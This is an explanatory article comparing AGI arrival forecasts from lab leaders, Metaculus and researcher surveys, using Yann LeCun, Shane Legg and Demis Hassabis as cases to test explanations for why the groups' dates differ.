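# Exceptions to the usual order of AGI forecasts by researchers, forecasting platforms and lab leaders

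## What is the usual order of AGI forecasts, and what counts as an exception?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most or all kinds of work. People have been forecasting its arrival for decades without agreeing on a single definition. Journalists and policy writers mostly quote three groups of forecasters: leaders of companies that build AI models, users of forecasting platforms, and AI researchers who answer surveys. Company leaders usually give the earliest dates, platform users later ones, and researchers the latest. As of late 2026, the best-known leaders' dates fall between the end of 2026 and 2028. The best-known platform question has a median date (the date by which forecasters give AGI a 50% chance of arriving) in April 2030, and the best-known researcher survey has one in 2047.

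Some people and groups don't fit the usual order. Their cases are useful because the common explanations for the order imply different exceptions. For example, if company leaders give early dates to attract investors, a leader with nothing to sell should give dates closer to those of academics.

### Where the dates come from

The researchers' date comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, several of whom work at the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, ran the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The paper came out in a journal only in October 2025, so the answers were already two years old by then.

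The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to judge feasibility, not adoption, exclude work such as jury service, where being human is the qualification, and assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Each of the 1,714 people who answered this question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named the number of years; the other half received the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 ahead, and named the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points to get a probability of HLMI by each year, then averaged these probabilities across respondents. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The group's median date is the year in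 which the average reaches 50%, so it need not match the middle respondent's answer.

The researchers' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Those asked to name years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, or about 2040, while those asked to name probabilities reached it after 34 years, or about 2057. That difference is as large as the gap between Metaculus' current median and the survey's. But even 2040 is a decade later than Metaculus' date, so the question format alone can't explain why the researchers come last.

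Metaculus, the most quoted forecasting platform, works like a running poll. Anyone can enter a probability distribution over dates and revise it at any time, and the site scores forecasters once a question resolves. It pools the current entries, giving recent ones more weight. Nearly all the Metaculus AGI dates that circulate come from two questions. In both, forecasters predict when someone will publicly announce a single system that passes a fixed set of tests.

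The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), the weak AGI question for short. The system must:

- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person;
- score 90% on pronoun puzzles that take common sense to solve;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
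- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

The general AI question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), has harder tests. The Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges, who may send images and audio, try to expose the machine. The system must also control a robot that assembles a model car, do well in every subject of a broad academic exam, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The question can resolve based on a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by a small panel.

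The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours objects in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this definition is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. The robotics test may delay the forecast date until long after AI can do remote office work. But the list doesn't require a system to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

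By mid-2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was 3 September 2027. The newest median for general AI, from 10 November 2026 or later, is 15 April 2030. Neither median has been steady. The general AI median was 4 April 2030 in early 2025, October 2033 by October 2025, February 2033 in early 2026 and November 2030 by the middle of that year. The newest median is only eleven days later than the one from early 2025, although the forecast moved by more than three years in between. A Metaculus median is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the forecast.

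Company leaders give their dates in interviews, essays and social media posts. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke to TIME in August 2026 for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). According to *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), from the industry newsletter Latent Space, he estimated in that interview that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he also describes as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are observed patterns in how models improve as developers use more computing power.

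Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote in a post of 31 August that he expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). About three weeks later, he no longer limited the forecast to digital work and said AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

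| Who | Milestone | Date given | When they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, in Latent Space | OpenAI declares internally that it has AGI | By December 2026 | August 2026 |
| Musk, in Marcus | Superhuman at anything digital | By end of 2027 | 31 August 2026 |
| Musk, in Mehta | AI beats "all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | September 2026 |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Likely if scaling laws hold one or two more years (about 2027–28) | June 2026 |
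| Metaculus, weak AGI question | One system passes four tests | Median 3 September 2027 | Mid-2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI question | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | Median 15 April 2030 | 10 November 2026 or later |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |

The usual order holds in this table only if the general AI question represents the platforms. The median for weak AGI falls within the range of the leaders' dates and is earlier than Musk's outer limit of 2028. The gaps also depend on the probability used, because the groups disagree much less about whether AGI might come soon than about how long it could take if it doesn't. The researchers' 50% date is 17 years later than Metaculus's, but their 25% date is only about four years later. 80,000 Hours puts the researchers' 25% date at around 2032, while Metaculus users' 25% date was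 March 2028 as of mid-2026.

### Why a remark is not a median

A platform forecast is a probability distribution, which Metaculus summarises with three dates. The lower quartile is the date by which forecasters give a 25% chance of AGI, the median the date for 50%, and the upper quartile the date for 75%. In mid-2026, these dates for weak AGI were 23 September 2026, 3 September 2027 and 1 November 2029. The upper quartile is more than two years from the median and the lower one less than a year, because forecasts can extend decades past the median but no earlier than the present. In a 2025 forecast on the same question, Metaculus users gave a 2.2% chance to dates after the year 2200. Such a long tail pulls the average well past the median. On Manifold, where people trade on predictions, the copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows an "expected" date in early 2036.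 That date is an average, so a six-year gap between it and a Metaculus median does not mean the two sites disagree by six years.

When someone says that AGI will come "in a few years", it is unclear which of these dates they mean, if any. In an interview that Fortune (2025) quoted, Altman said he would be "very surprised" if extraordinarily capable models, able to do things people cannot, did not exist by 2030. People say they would be very surprised if something didn't happen when they think it is 90% or 95% likely, so treating 2030 as Altman's median would make his forecast seem later than it is.

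Amodei's sentence is conditional. As an invented example, suppose someone gives the scaling laws a 60% chance of holding for two more years, and gives powerful AI an 80% chance of arriving in that time if they hold and no chance if they don't. The overall chance of powerful AI within two years is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Because that is below one half, this person's median is more than two years away, even though the sentence sounds like a forecast of powerful AI within two. Amodei may well be more confident than this, but we can't tell from his essay.

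Other remarks have no testable content. In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity, a hypothetical point after which AI advances too fast for people to follow, had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). OpenAI later launched its GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Then, on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was on the eve of the singularity (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). If Altman's two statements are read as forecasts, the singularity moved from the past to the future.

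Some analysts convert remarks into medians anyway. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting tools, does this in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which plots medians for Amodei and for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind beside those of people who publish careful forecasts. Hassabis tends to give later dates than the three leaders in the table. FutureSearch concedes that the single definition it applies to all these people fits some of them only loosely, and that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions or never update them.

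How the lab leaders' statements are interpreted has little effect on their order relative to the researchers, because no reasonable reading of Altman, Amodei or Musk would change a forecast of 2027 to one of 2047. The gap between the leaders and Metaculus is only two or three years, though, and reading one "if" differently could close it.

### Four ways to break the order

One person's forecast can differ from their group's. The best-known example among company leaders is Yann LeCun, who founded an AI company but doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level AI.

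Superforecasters, a group outside the usual three, can also be an exception. They are people with high measured accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Their methods are much like those of the better platform users, so the two groups should give similar dates, but the superforecasters' dates were later than even the researchers'. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. Researchers answering in 2023 put the 25% date about fifteen years earlier, though ChatGPT had come out in between.

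In other cases, the same people give different dates because the question has changed. In mid-2026, Metaculus users put general AI three years after weak AGI, and the researchers who put HLMI in 2047 put the full automation of all occupations in 2116. A writer can therefore make either group look early or late by choosing which questions to compare.

The order can also reverse over time. In 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median for general AI was around 2070, 50 years away. Researchers gave 2061 for HLMI in a 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022. The milestones differ and the comparison is rough, but on these figures Metaculus once had the latest forecast of the three groups. Its median has since moved about 40 years earlier, and the researchers' median has moved 13 years earlier.

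A case counts as an exception only if the forecasts refer to roughly the same milestone, give dates for the same probability, and were made at about the same time. Some apparent exceptions don't meet these conditions. If a company leader's 90% date falls after a platform's median, for example, the leader's own median may still be earlier.

### Six explanations and what they predict

80,000 Hours briefly mentions most of the reasons people give for the usual order. These reasons could all be true, and each is useful because it suggests what to expect from people who don't fit the order.

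According to the incentive explanation, lab leaders give early dates for AGI because doing so helps them raise money, recruit and gain influence. If so, leaders who gain less from excitement about AGI should give later dates, and former employees should push their forecasts later once they have nothing to promote.

A more charitable explanation is that lab leaders give early dates because they have inside knowledge of unreleased models and research plans. If so, people with the same access should largely agree with each other. Outsiders should rarely give earlier dates than insiders, and their forecasts should move towards the insiders' as the models are released.

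According to the selection explanation, people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join labs and to forecast AI on platforms, and the job doesn't change their minds. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus' forecasters are unusually interested in AI. If the explanation is right, people should have held their early forecasts before they started the job, and a panel recruited without regard to interest in AI should give later dates. Grace and colleagues checked their own survey for a related problem and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

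The forecasting-method explanation is that trained forecasters who receive scores reason about the future differently from researchers and executives. If this is right, their forecasts should differ even when everyone has the same information. Skilled forecasters from different places should agree more with each other than with AI experts, and discussion should not lead the two groups to agree.

The survey-age explanation is that researchers' forecasts look late because their survey is from 2023, while the forecasts compared with it are from 2026. Researchers' HLMI date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it could have shifted substantially in the three years since. If so, a new survey should give a date much closer to the platforms' forecasts.

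The last explanation is that the groups define AGI differently, so they are predicting dates for different milestones. If so, the gaps between their forecasts should shrink when everyone answers the same question and widen again when only the wording changes.

A single exception has limited bearing on these explanations. Suppose nine of ten lab leaders say 2028 and the tenth says 2045. Their average is 2029.7, still a few months before Metaculus' forecast of April 2030, and their median is still 2028. Lab leaders as a group still give earlier dates than platforms, even though one of them doesn't.

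People often make the stronger claim that anyone with a stake in an AI company will predict that AGI is near. One leader with a real stake who gives a late date would refute that, provided the date is comparable with other forecasts. The weaker claim, that financial interest makes forecasts earlier on the whole, is harder to refute, because the same leader might have given an even later date, such as 2060, without a company to run.

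## What does Yann LeCun's scepticism show about commercial incentives?

Yann LeCun has a large stake in AI and thinks human-level AI is a long way off. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He spent 12 years at Meta, the last seven as its chief AI scientist, before leaving in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised about $1.03 billion in March 2026. If his dates are late, he is a counterexample to the claim that everyone with a financial stake in AI expects AGI soon.

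### The dates he has given

LeCun rarely names a year for human-level AI. He tends to give a minimum wait, or say what would have to go right first. In December 2023 he said on LinkedIn that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). In a 2024 interview he said it would take at least a decade, and probably much longer.

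LeCun was a little more specific in October 2024. He thought human-level AI could arrive in a decade or so if researchers pursued what he calls world models, according to *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024). In an interview that month for Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he said that if current theories worked and no big obstacles appeared, researchers would know in six or seven years whether they were on a good path to animal-level intelligence. Then, "if we are lucky", human-level intelligence would follow "within the decade". He could have meant by 2034, ten years after the interview, or by about 2041, ten years after the path became clear.

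LeCun has been vaguer about timing since leaving Meta. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said machines would surpass people across the board "maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine" (French Tech Journal, *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit*, 2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about superintelligence, so the remark may be weak evidence of when he expects AI to merely match people.

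LeCun came closer to giving a date in a lecture on 1 April 2026, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. He added that the problem was "almost certainly much harder than we think".

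| When | LeCun's position | What he said | What it implies for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Meta | Clearly not in the next five years | After 2028 |
| 2024 | Meta | At least a decade, probably much more | 2034 at the earliest |
| October 2024 | Meta | A decade or so, by way of world models | About 2034 |
| October 2024 | Meta | Within the decade, with luck, once the path is clear | 2034 or about 2041 in a good case |
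| February 2026 | AMI, raising money | Superintelligence possibly not in his lifetime | No date |
| April 2026 | AMI, after the round | At best on a good path within five years | After April 2031 |

None of these is a median, but the April 2026 remark describes LeCun's best case. Even in that case, human-level AI would come after April 2031, which is a year later than the date by which Metaculus users now give general AI a 50% chance. His median must be later still, so he is a real exception among lab leaders, whose dates would be expected to be earlier than the platforms'.

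LeCun is not clearly an exception to the order as a whole. His 2024 estimate of about 2034 falls between the platforms' dates and the researchers' 2047. It is unclear from his 2026 remarks whether he has since moved closer to the researchers. He was 65 when he spoke in New Delhi and could expect to live roughly another 20 years, so "possibly not in mine" would fit a date in the late 2040s. It would also fit a much earlier date, because he said "possibly" and was talking about superintelligence.

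### Why he expects language models to fall short

LeCun is confident that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he doubts the current approach, large language models (LLMs). These are the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. He discusses his confidence and gives his reasons for doubt in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), in which the Google executive James Manyika interviews him.

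An LLM learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. With a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens, the model can give each one a probability. But even a small black-and-white video frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10^157,826 forms. No model can list a probability for each, and most of the detail isn't predictable from earlier frames anyway.

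The model could instead output a single best guess, but that guess can be a blur of several outcomes. If a ball might roll left or right, the guess with the lowest average squared error is a faint ball in both places. LeCun made this point at a Paris conference in July 2026, covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. If a camera pans across a room, the model can't predict what will come into view, so it produces a blurry average. Modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one plausible future. LeCun's deeper complaint still applies to them, because their computation goes into details that don't matter for deciding what to do.

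His argument centres on how a machine decides what to do. He uses "world model" to mean a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A machine with such a model can plan by predicting where each action in a possible sequence would lead, comparing the result with its goal and searching for a better sequence. People plan this way in situations they have never met before.

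LeCun says a pure LLM does no such search. It produces one token at a time, with a fixed number of computing steps for each. Developers can have it write many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but LeCun calls this a very primitive form of search. He also thinks machines should search over abstract descriptions of the world, because text is the wrong medium for most plans.

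LeCun also does not think more training would fill the gap. Developers pay experts to write answers to common questions and train the model on them, but there are always uncommon questions left to cover. A system that seemed brilliant can fail on something basic because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

By The Next Web's account, he also puts all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, and says a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through the eyes. For a child awake 12 hours a day, that is about 1.6 megabytes a second. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because one moment of vision is almost identical to the next, so the bytes are not equally informative. LeCun replies that this redundancy makes it possible to learn how the world works. But children born blind also grow up intelligent, so that much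 visual data can't be necessary.

### What he proposes instead

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns a video clip into a compact description, and a predictor uses that description to predict the description of what comes next. Developers train both parts together so that the prediction matches the encoder's description of what actually comes next. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce pixels, it can leave out details it can't predict, such as the path of each droplet when a bottle breaks, and keep the fact that the bottle will fall.

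The method fails if the encoder gives every clip the same description, because the predictor is then always right even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the technical work on JEPA aims to prevent it, for example by rewarding descriptions that carry more information.

The best published evidence dates from LeCun's time at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of a June 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, without any data from either laboratory. This is good evidence that a system can learn to plan simple physical actions mostly by watching. But picking up an object is far from what a ten-year-old can do, let alone human-level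 AI.

LeCun expects AGI to take a long time because he thinks some of the necessary ideas are missing. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he gives the example of planning a trip from New York to Paris. A person breaks the trip into stages and the stages into movements. Engineers can build a two-level planner by hand, but LeCun said nobody had any idea how a machine could learn the levels for itself. In New Delhi, he also said that scientists had wrongly promised four or five times in 70 years that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years.

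Someone could accept most of LeCun's technical case against LLMs and still expect AGI fairly soon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also thinks AI may need one or two more breakthroughs, but he gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). LeCun's late dates therefore depend on a separate judgement about how quickly researchers find new ideas, as well as on his technical case.

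### Recent results

The most serious challenge to LeCun's scepticism comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

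It was one of many such results in 2026. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) also list the refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and hundreds of answers to lesser open questions. They object that these proofs don't give people understanding, as a proof should. That may be a good reason for mathematicians to be disappointed, but it doesn't support LeCun's claim, which was about what the systems can do.

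These results are very hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim in February 2026 that LLMs mostly retrieve what people already know. By October he had made an exception for mathematics and software development. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul, five weeks before the Riemann proof, that current AI only replayed accumulated human knowledge outside those two fields.

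The exception fits LeCun's theory better than it may seem to. In his conversation with Manyika, he pointed out that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can try many candidates and learn from its own successes. This crude kind of search works best in mathematics and software. Marcus (2026) adds in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. If so, a person may have supplied much of the high-level planning that LeCun thinks machines can't yet learn. Still, LeCun called such search "very primitive", and it has now helped to settle a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years.

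His claims about the physical world have held up better. In July 2026 he could still point out that there were no domestic robots and no cars able to drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. How much this matters for AGI depends on the milestone. Musk's forecast of superhuman AI at "anything digital" could come true without capable robots, but the researchers' HLMI covers every task, and Metaculus' general AI question includes assembling a model car. LeCun therefore disagrees with other lab leaders partly about what counts as human-level and partly about how fast AI is improving.

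### Did his dates change when he needed investors?

LeCun's change of employer is a rough natural experiment. Meta could pay for AI out of its advertising business, whereas at AMI he needed outside investors to fund a laboratory with no product. If lab leaders give early AGI dates to raise money, his dates should have moved earlier when he changed jobs around the end of 2025.

Less than a month after announcing his departure, LeCun was in talks to raise €500 million at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, according to Smith's *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (2025). Four days before that report, The Information Bottleneck podcast released *EP20* (2025), in which he called the usual route to superintelligence through LLMs "complete bullshit". He made the New Delhi remark about his own lifetime in February, a few weeks before the round closed. In March he had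 raised almost 80% more than he sought, at the same $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

There is no sign that LeCun brought his dates forward for investors. The best comparison is between his statements in October 2024, at Meta, and April 2026, at AMI, because they were about nearly the same thing. At Meta he thought researchers would know by 2030 or 2031 whether they were on a good path to animal-level intelligence. At AMI he thought that, at best, they would be convinced by 2031 that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. The year hardly changed, and although the more ambitious 2026 milestone makes him sound slightly more optimistic, he no longer said that human-level AI might follow within the decade.

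AMI Labs didn't need an AGI date to raise the money, either. In its *Official launch* (2026), the company thanked investors who believed in its "vision of universally intelligent systems" and gave no date for achieving it.

LeCun is only one example, and he may have been unusually resistant to commercial pressure. He had publicly criticised forecasts of early AGI for years, so suddenly changing his view would have looked opportunistic. He was also famous enough to choose investors who already agreed with him. A less well-known founder might have felt more pressure to promise AGI sooner.

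LeCun has been more hopeful about products than about human-level AI. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* (2026) reports that he had indicated AMI might have no product for about five years, but told the BBC in July 2026 that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch's own median forecast for AMI's first public release is March 2028. If commercial pressure affects what LeCun says, it should show in his product forecasts, since AMI's likely customers want to control factories and engines and have little reason to care when AI will match people at everything. But his forecast may also have changed because the company made progress.

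LeCun's scepticism during his years at Meta is in some ways harder to explain by commercial incentives. Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres for LLMs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted superintelligence. LeCun said in Davos that his doubts had made him unpopular at the company. He later said that Zuckerberg had supported his research, so the doubts may have harmed him little. Even so, a chief scientist who adjusted his forecasts to suit his employer would have given different ones.

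### Scepticism can be good for business

LeCun's scepticism also serves his commercial interests, because nobody would need his company, AMI, if LLMs could reach human-level AI by growing larger. AMI's investors have reason to spread his doubts as well. *AI for the Real World* reports an interview in which LeCun answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence, and notes that AMI is in the portfolio of the investment firm Zetta. In Paris, LeCun told Europeans that they could still win because Silicon Valley was stuck on a single approach.

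LeCun held these views before AMI existed, so it can't be their origin. But he had a possible commercial motive at Meta too. Meta was then letting anyone download its models for free, and critics argued that powerful AI was too dangerous for that. In the Fridman interview, LeCun said that restricting access to AI would leave a few companies in control of everyone's information. Free downloads look safer if human-level AI is far off. Meta also spent 2025 trying to catch up with its rivals, and a company without the best model has an interest in saying that the best model isn't worth much.

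Commercial motives for a forecast are too easy to find. Early dates help Altman attract investors, and late dates help LeCun by discrediting his competitors. But if LeCun had predicted AGI by 2028, one could have said that he was trying to raise money for AMI. Since commercial incentives can explain either date after the fact, we couldn't have used them to predict which one he would give.

Suppose, for illustration, there is a 50% chance that money shapes a leader's forecasts, and that leaders unaffected by money are equally likely to give early or late dates. If the incentive theory is that affected leaders give early dates nine times in ten, a late date should lower your estimate to about 17%. If the theory is that they are equally likely to give either, your estimate should stay at 50% whatever date the leader gives. LeCun's example doesn't count against this more flexible version, but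 only because no date could count for or against it.

Testing the theory requires looking at what a company sells before looking at its leader's dates. If the theory is right, leaders of companies that sell LLMs, or the chips to run them, should give early dates. Altman and Amodei do, and Fortune pointed out in March 2025 that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, also gave an early date, saying in 2023 that AI would be fairly competitive with people within five years. LeCun attributed this to Huang's interests, saying, "There is an AI war, and he's supplying the weapons", as quoted by OODA Loop. Nvidia has since invested in AMI, which presumably also needs chips.

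These cases fit the theory, but they would also fit if Altman, Amodei and Huang simply believed what they said. In an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei is sincere rather than making a sales pitch. He also described warnings from Amodei and Altman that AI could kill everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". On LeCun's view, then, at least some of what rival leaders say about powerful AI is bad for their business, although a company might frighten the public and still excite investors.

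If commercial incentives shape forecasts, the leader of a company selling an alternative to LLMs should say that LLMs will fail and that the alternative will soon succeed. LeCun says that LLMs will fail and calls world models the next AI revolution, but he doesn't claim that world models will produce human-level AI soon. In April 2026 he told his audience that success was probably further away than anyone thought. His doubts about LLMs are useful to AMI, but the company doesn't clearly benefit from his doubts about everyone's timetable, including his own.

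LeCun is therefore a counterexample to the strong claim that a financial stake always produces an early date, but not to the weaker one about lab leaders on average. His career fits the selection explanation better. He had argued against relying on LLMs for years before he left Meta, then started a company based on that view with backing from investors who shared it. Leaders with early dates may also have held their views before they joined or founded their companies.

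## Why do people with inside knowledge of AI labs disagree about dates?

If the inside-knowledge explanation is right, two people who see the same unreleased models should roughly agree on when AGI will come. Someone who leaves a lab should also keep forecasting about the same date for a while, because they still know what they learned there.

LeCun had inside knowledge at Meta and still expected AGI late, but he thought his colleagues were building the wrong technology. Comparing the forecasts of insiders with more faith in LLMs is a better test of whether inside knowledge leads people to agree on dates.

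### Two founders of the same lab

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so they have had similar access to its research for over 15 years. Legg's date has hardly moved. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave a probability distribution for human-level AI with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, which puts his median between the two. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He gave the same date on Google DeepMind's own podcast in December 2025, by then applying it to "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. He expected full AGI, which would also match the most exceptional human achievements, to take longer.

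Hassabis has a stricter definition of AGI. Kahn reports that he wants a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he now proposes an "Einstein Test" for such a system. He had already described the idea to the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, asking whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

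In January 2026, a month after Legg repeated his 2028 date for minimal AGI, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away. They may disagree less than it seems, because Hassabis's definition of AGI is closer to what Legg calls full AGI.

Legg's forecast is harder to explain by inside knowledge. He settled on his date years before anyone had built a large language model, and over the next fourteen years, with privileged access, he moved it by a year or two at most. This fits the selection explanation much better, since he already expected AGI in the 2020s when he was starting DeepMind.

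His early date doesn't seem to depend on a sudden takeoff either. In a paper summarised in *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, Legg and 13 colleagues expect superintelligence to come through a series of breakthroughs. They think one explosive leap is unlikely, but add that "runaway acceleration cannot be ruled out".

Coverage of an earlier DeepMind paper shows how easily a lab can seem to have a single date. The April 2025 paper, which Legg also co-wrote, called it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the rival lab Anthropic, covered it in *Import AI 407* under the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030", which presented a possibility as a forecast.

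### Hassabis moved with the crowd

Unlike Legg, Hassabis has changed his forecast several times. Around the start of 2025, he told Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably three to five years away". After giving a longer estimate at Davos, he shortened it again. The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and that in June he said three to five years, give or take one. He gave the June estimate in a conversation at Stanford's business school, written up for the school by McDowell (2026). In October, he told the Wall Street Journal that it would take two to three years.

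The Paper calls his October estimate his most urgent so far. It gives the shortest wait of any of his estimates, but the predicted years are almost the same as those he gave in early 2025.

| When | Wait Hassabis gave | Years this implies | Midpoint | Metaculus median for general AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 | Early 2029 | April 2030 |
| January 2026 | 5–10 years | 2031–2036 | Mid-2033 | February 2033 |
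| June 2026 | 3–5 years | 2029–2031 | Mid-2030 | November 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | April 2029 | April 2030 |

Hassabis changed his forecasts at the same time as Metaculus users, most of whom have never seen an unreleased model. Both moved their dates later by several years during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. The midpoints of his ranges are never much more than a year from the Metaculus median. If his dates came mainly from what he saw inside DeepMind, he should have moved first, and Metaculus should have followed as the models were released.

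Four spoken remarks are too few to rule out that he was a couple of months ahead. The table also uses the midpoint of a range, which is not a median. At Davos he gave AGI a 50% chance "within the decade". If he meant by 2030, his median was about three years earlier than the midpoint in the table. Metaculus users may also have changed their forecasts partly because they read his interviews.

But other forecasters moved their dates in the same way. FutureSearch compared the dates given by 15 people and groups at four points between 2023 and April 2026. Amodei moved his date later during 2025, as did Metaculus users and the independent forecaster Peter Wildeford. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. FutureSearch attributes this last change to rapid progress at Anthropic, which outsiders could see in its products.

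Hassabis gave his October date after stepping back from running DeepMind. In August he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced him as DeepMind's chief. In *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), Kavukcuoglu says that the two still work closely together but that Hassabis's priorities have moved away from research on leading language models. Hassabis could presumably still see whatever he wanted, but his date moved earlier as he became less involved with the models that were supposed to justify it. According to The Paper, one of his reasons came from Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, which plans to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026.

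### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

Hassabis gave his longest estimate at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where he and Amodei shared a session called "The Day After AGI". They disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Kahn reports that Amodei told an audience at Davos that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Hassabis said that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

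Amodei's second milestone would arrive by January 2028, at least three years before the start of Hassabis's range. Part of that gap comes from their different definitions. A system could do Nobel-level research in several fields and still lack some ability that Hassabis requires, such as learning a new skill from a few examples. He also thinks that proposing an important conjecture is much harder than proving one, so a system that only proved other people's conjectures wouldn't count as AGI for him.

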